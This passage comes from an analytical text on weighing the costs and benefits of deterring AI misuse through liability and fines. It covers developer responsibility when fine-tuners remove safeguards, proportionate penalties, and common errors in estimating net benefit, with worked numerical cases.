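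The developer might argue that it should be less liable because the fine-tuner removed the safeguards. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) would shift liability from the developer to the deployer or user when somebody removes the safeguards from a model accessed through an API. In case one, the developer's liability should fall only slightly, because its own tests had predicted what the fine-tuner would do.

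Regulating a blameless company still requires a sanction for disobedience. The encyclopedia distinguishes punishment, which expresses condemnation, from mere penalties such as parking tickets. A modest fixed fine for failing to check a customer's identity can be a mere penalty, but a fine large enough to close the company could not plausibly be one.

This limit on severity can change the calculation. Suppose r was 0.8 for the host only because the deterrer threatened a ruinous fine, and a proportionate fine would lower it to 0.4. The net benefit of punishing the host in case one then falls from 9.2 to −0.4, unless the smaller fine also reduces K by making the host less likely to turn away lawful customers. The deterrer should therefore estimate r from a penalty it could fairly impose.

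Some critics call theories like Hart's ad hoc because they combine two kinds of reason. Others object that deterrence uses offenders as a means of frightening other people. A common reply is that a state doesn't treat offenders *merely* as means if it punishes only the guilty and only in proportion. That reply is good enough for this decision, though it depends on a workable idea of what each party deserves.

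### Common errors and how to spot them

| Error | Sign of it | Effect on the estimated net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Counting removed files as prevented harm | The agency reports removals but not use elsewhere | Too high |
| Adding the effects of overlapping measures | The separate savings add up to more than the combined saving | Too high |
| Subtracting substitutes twice | H already leaves out harm that other models would cause, and d is applied to the same substitutes | Too low |
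| Taking credit for existing good conduct | r includes companies that had already complied | Too high |
| Treating a worst case as the expected harm | H describes a disaster without its probability | Too high |
| Leaving lawful users out | K contains only the agency's budget | Too high |
| Counting fines as a benefit | The benefit grows with the fine although nobody behaves differently | Too high |
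| Multiplying averages that are related | r is the share of companies that comply, not the share of harm they carry | Too high or too low |
| Ignoring how parties adapt | s and d stay the same year after year | Usually too high |

Removal counts can be misleading, though agencies can collect them easily. Wang and colleagues found that model sites themselves had mirrored about 41% of the image models in their survey, so deleting one listing often leaves another. Website visits can be misleading in the same way, as the booter seizures showed.

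In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) accuse American officials of concentrating on worst cases and of adding probabilities that they should have multiplied. If an attack has three stages that each succeed 20% of the time, multiplying the probabilities gives a 0.8% chance of success, while adding them gives 60%.

Multiplying the terms can also give the wrong answer. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, warns that formulas of this type can misdirect spending on protection against terrorism, partly because their terms may be related. In case one, r is 0.8 for the host. If there are actually many hosts and 80% of them comply, the formula is accurate only if 80% of the harm passes through those hosts. If only half does, because criminals prefer careless hosts, the threat prevents 12 instead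 of 19.2, and the net benefit falls from 9.2 to 2. The deterrer can correct this by weighting each host by the harm that passes through it.

Adaptation is harder to correct because it depends on the policy itself. If customers split their orders to stay below a size threshold, and that cuts the compute provider's s from 0.3 to 0.2, its net benefit in case one falls from 8.7 to 3.8. K would rise if the provider became overcautious and refused lawful customers. The deterrer should estimate these reactions before it announces the threat, then measure use and displacement again after several months.

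*The Green Book* also tells officials to correct for optimism by lowering expected benefits and raising expected costs in line with their past forecasting errors. If earlier crackdowns prevented three-quarters as much harm as officials predicted and cost a fifth more than predicted, the host's figures in case one become 14.4 for harm prevented and 12 for K, leaving a net benefit of 2.4.

A threat with a positive net benefit may still not be the best use of the money. Stewart and Mueller (2013) compared American air marshals, who cost $1.2 billion a year, with a package that cut their budget to $300 million and spent another $57.5 million on armed pilots and secondary cockpit barriers. A deterrer should make the same comparison. If spending 10 on fixing vulnerable software would prevent 25 of harm, the net benefit would be 15. That is more than the net benefit of threatening the host alone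 and almost as much as that of threatening both the host and the compute provider, and nobody would be punished.
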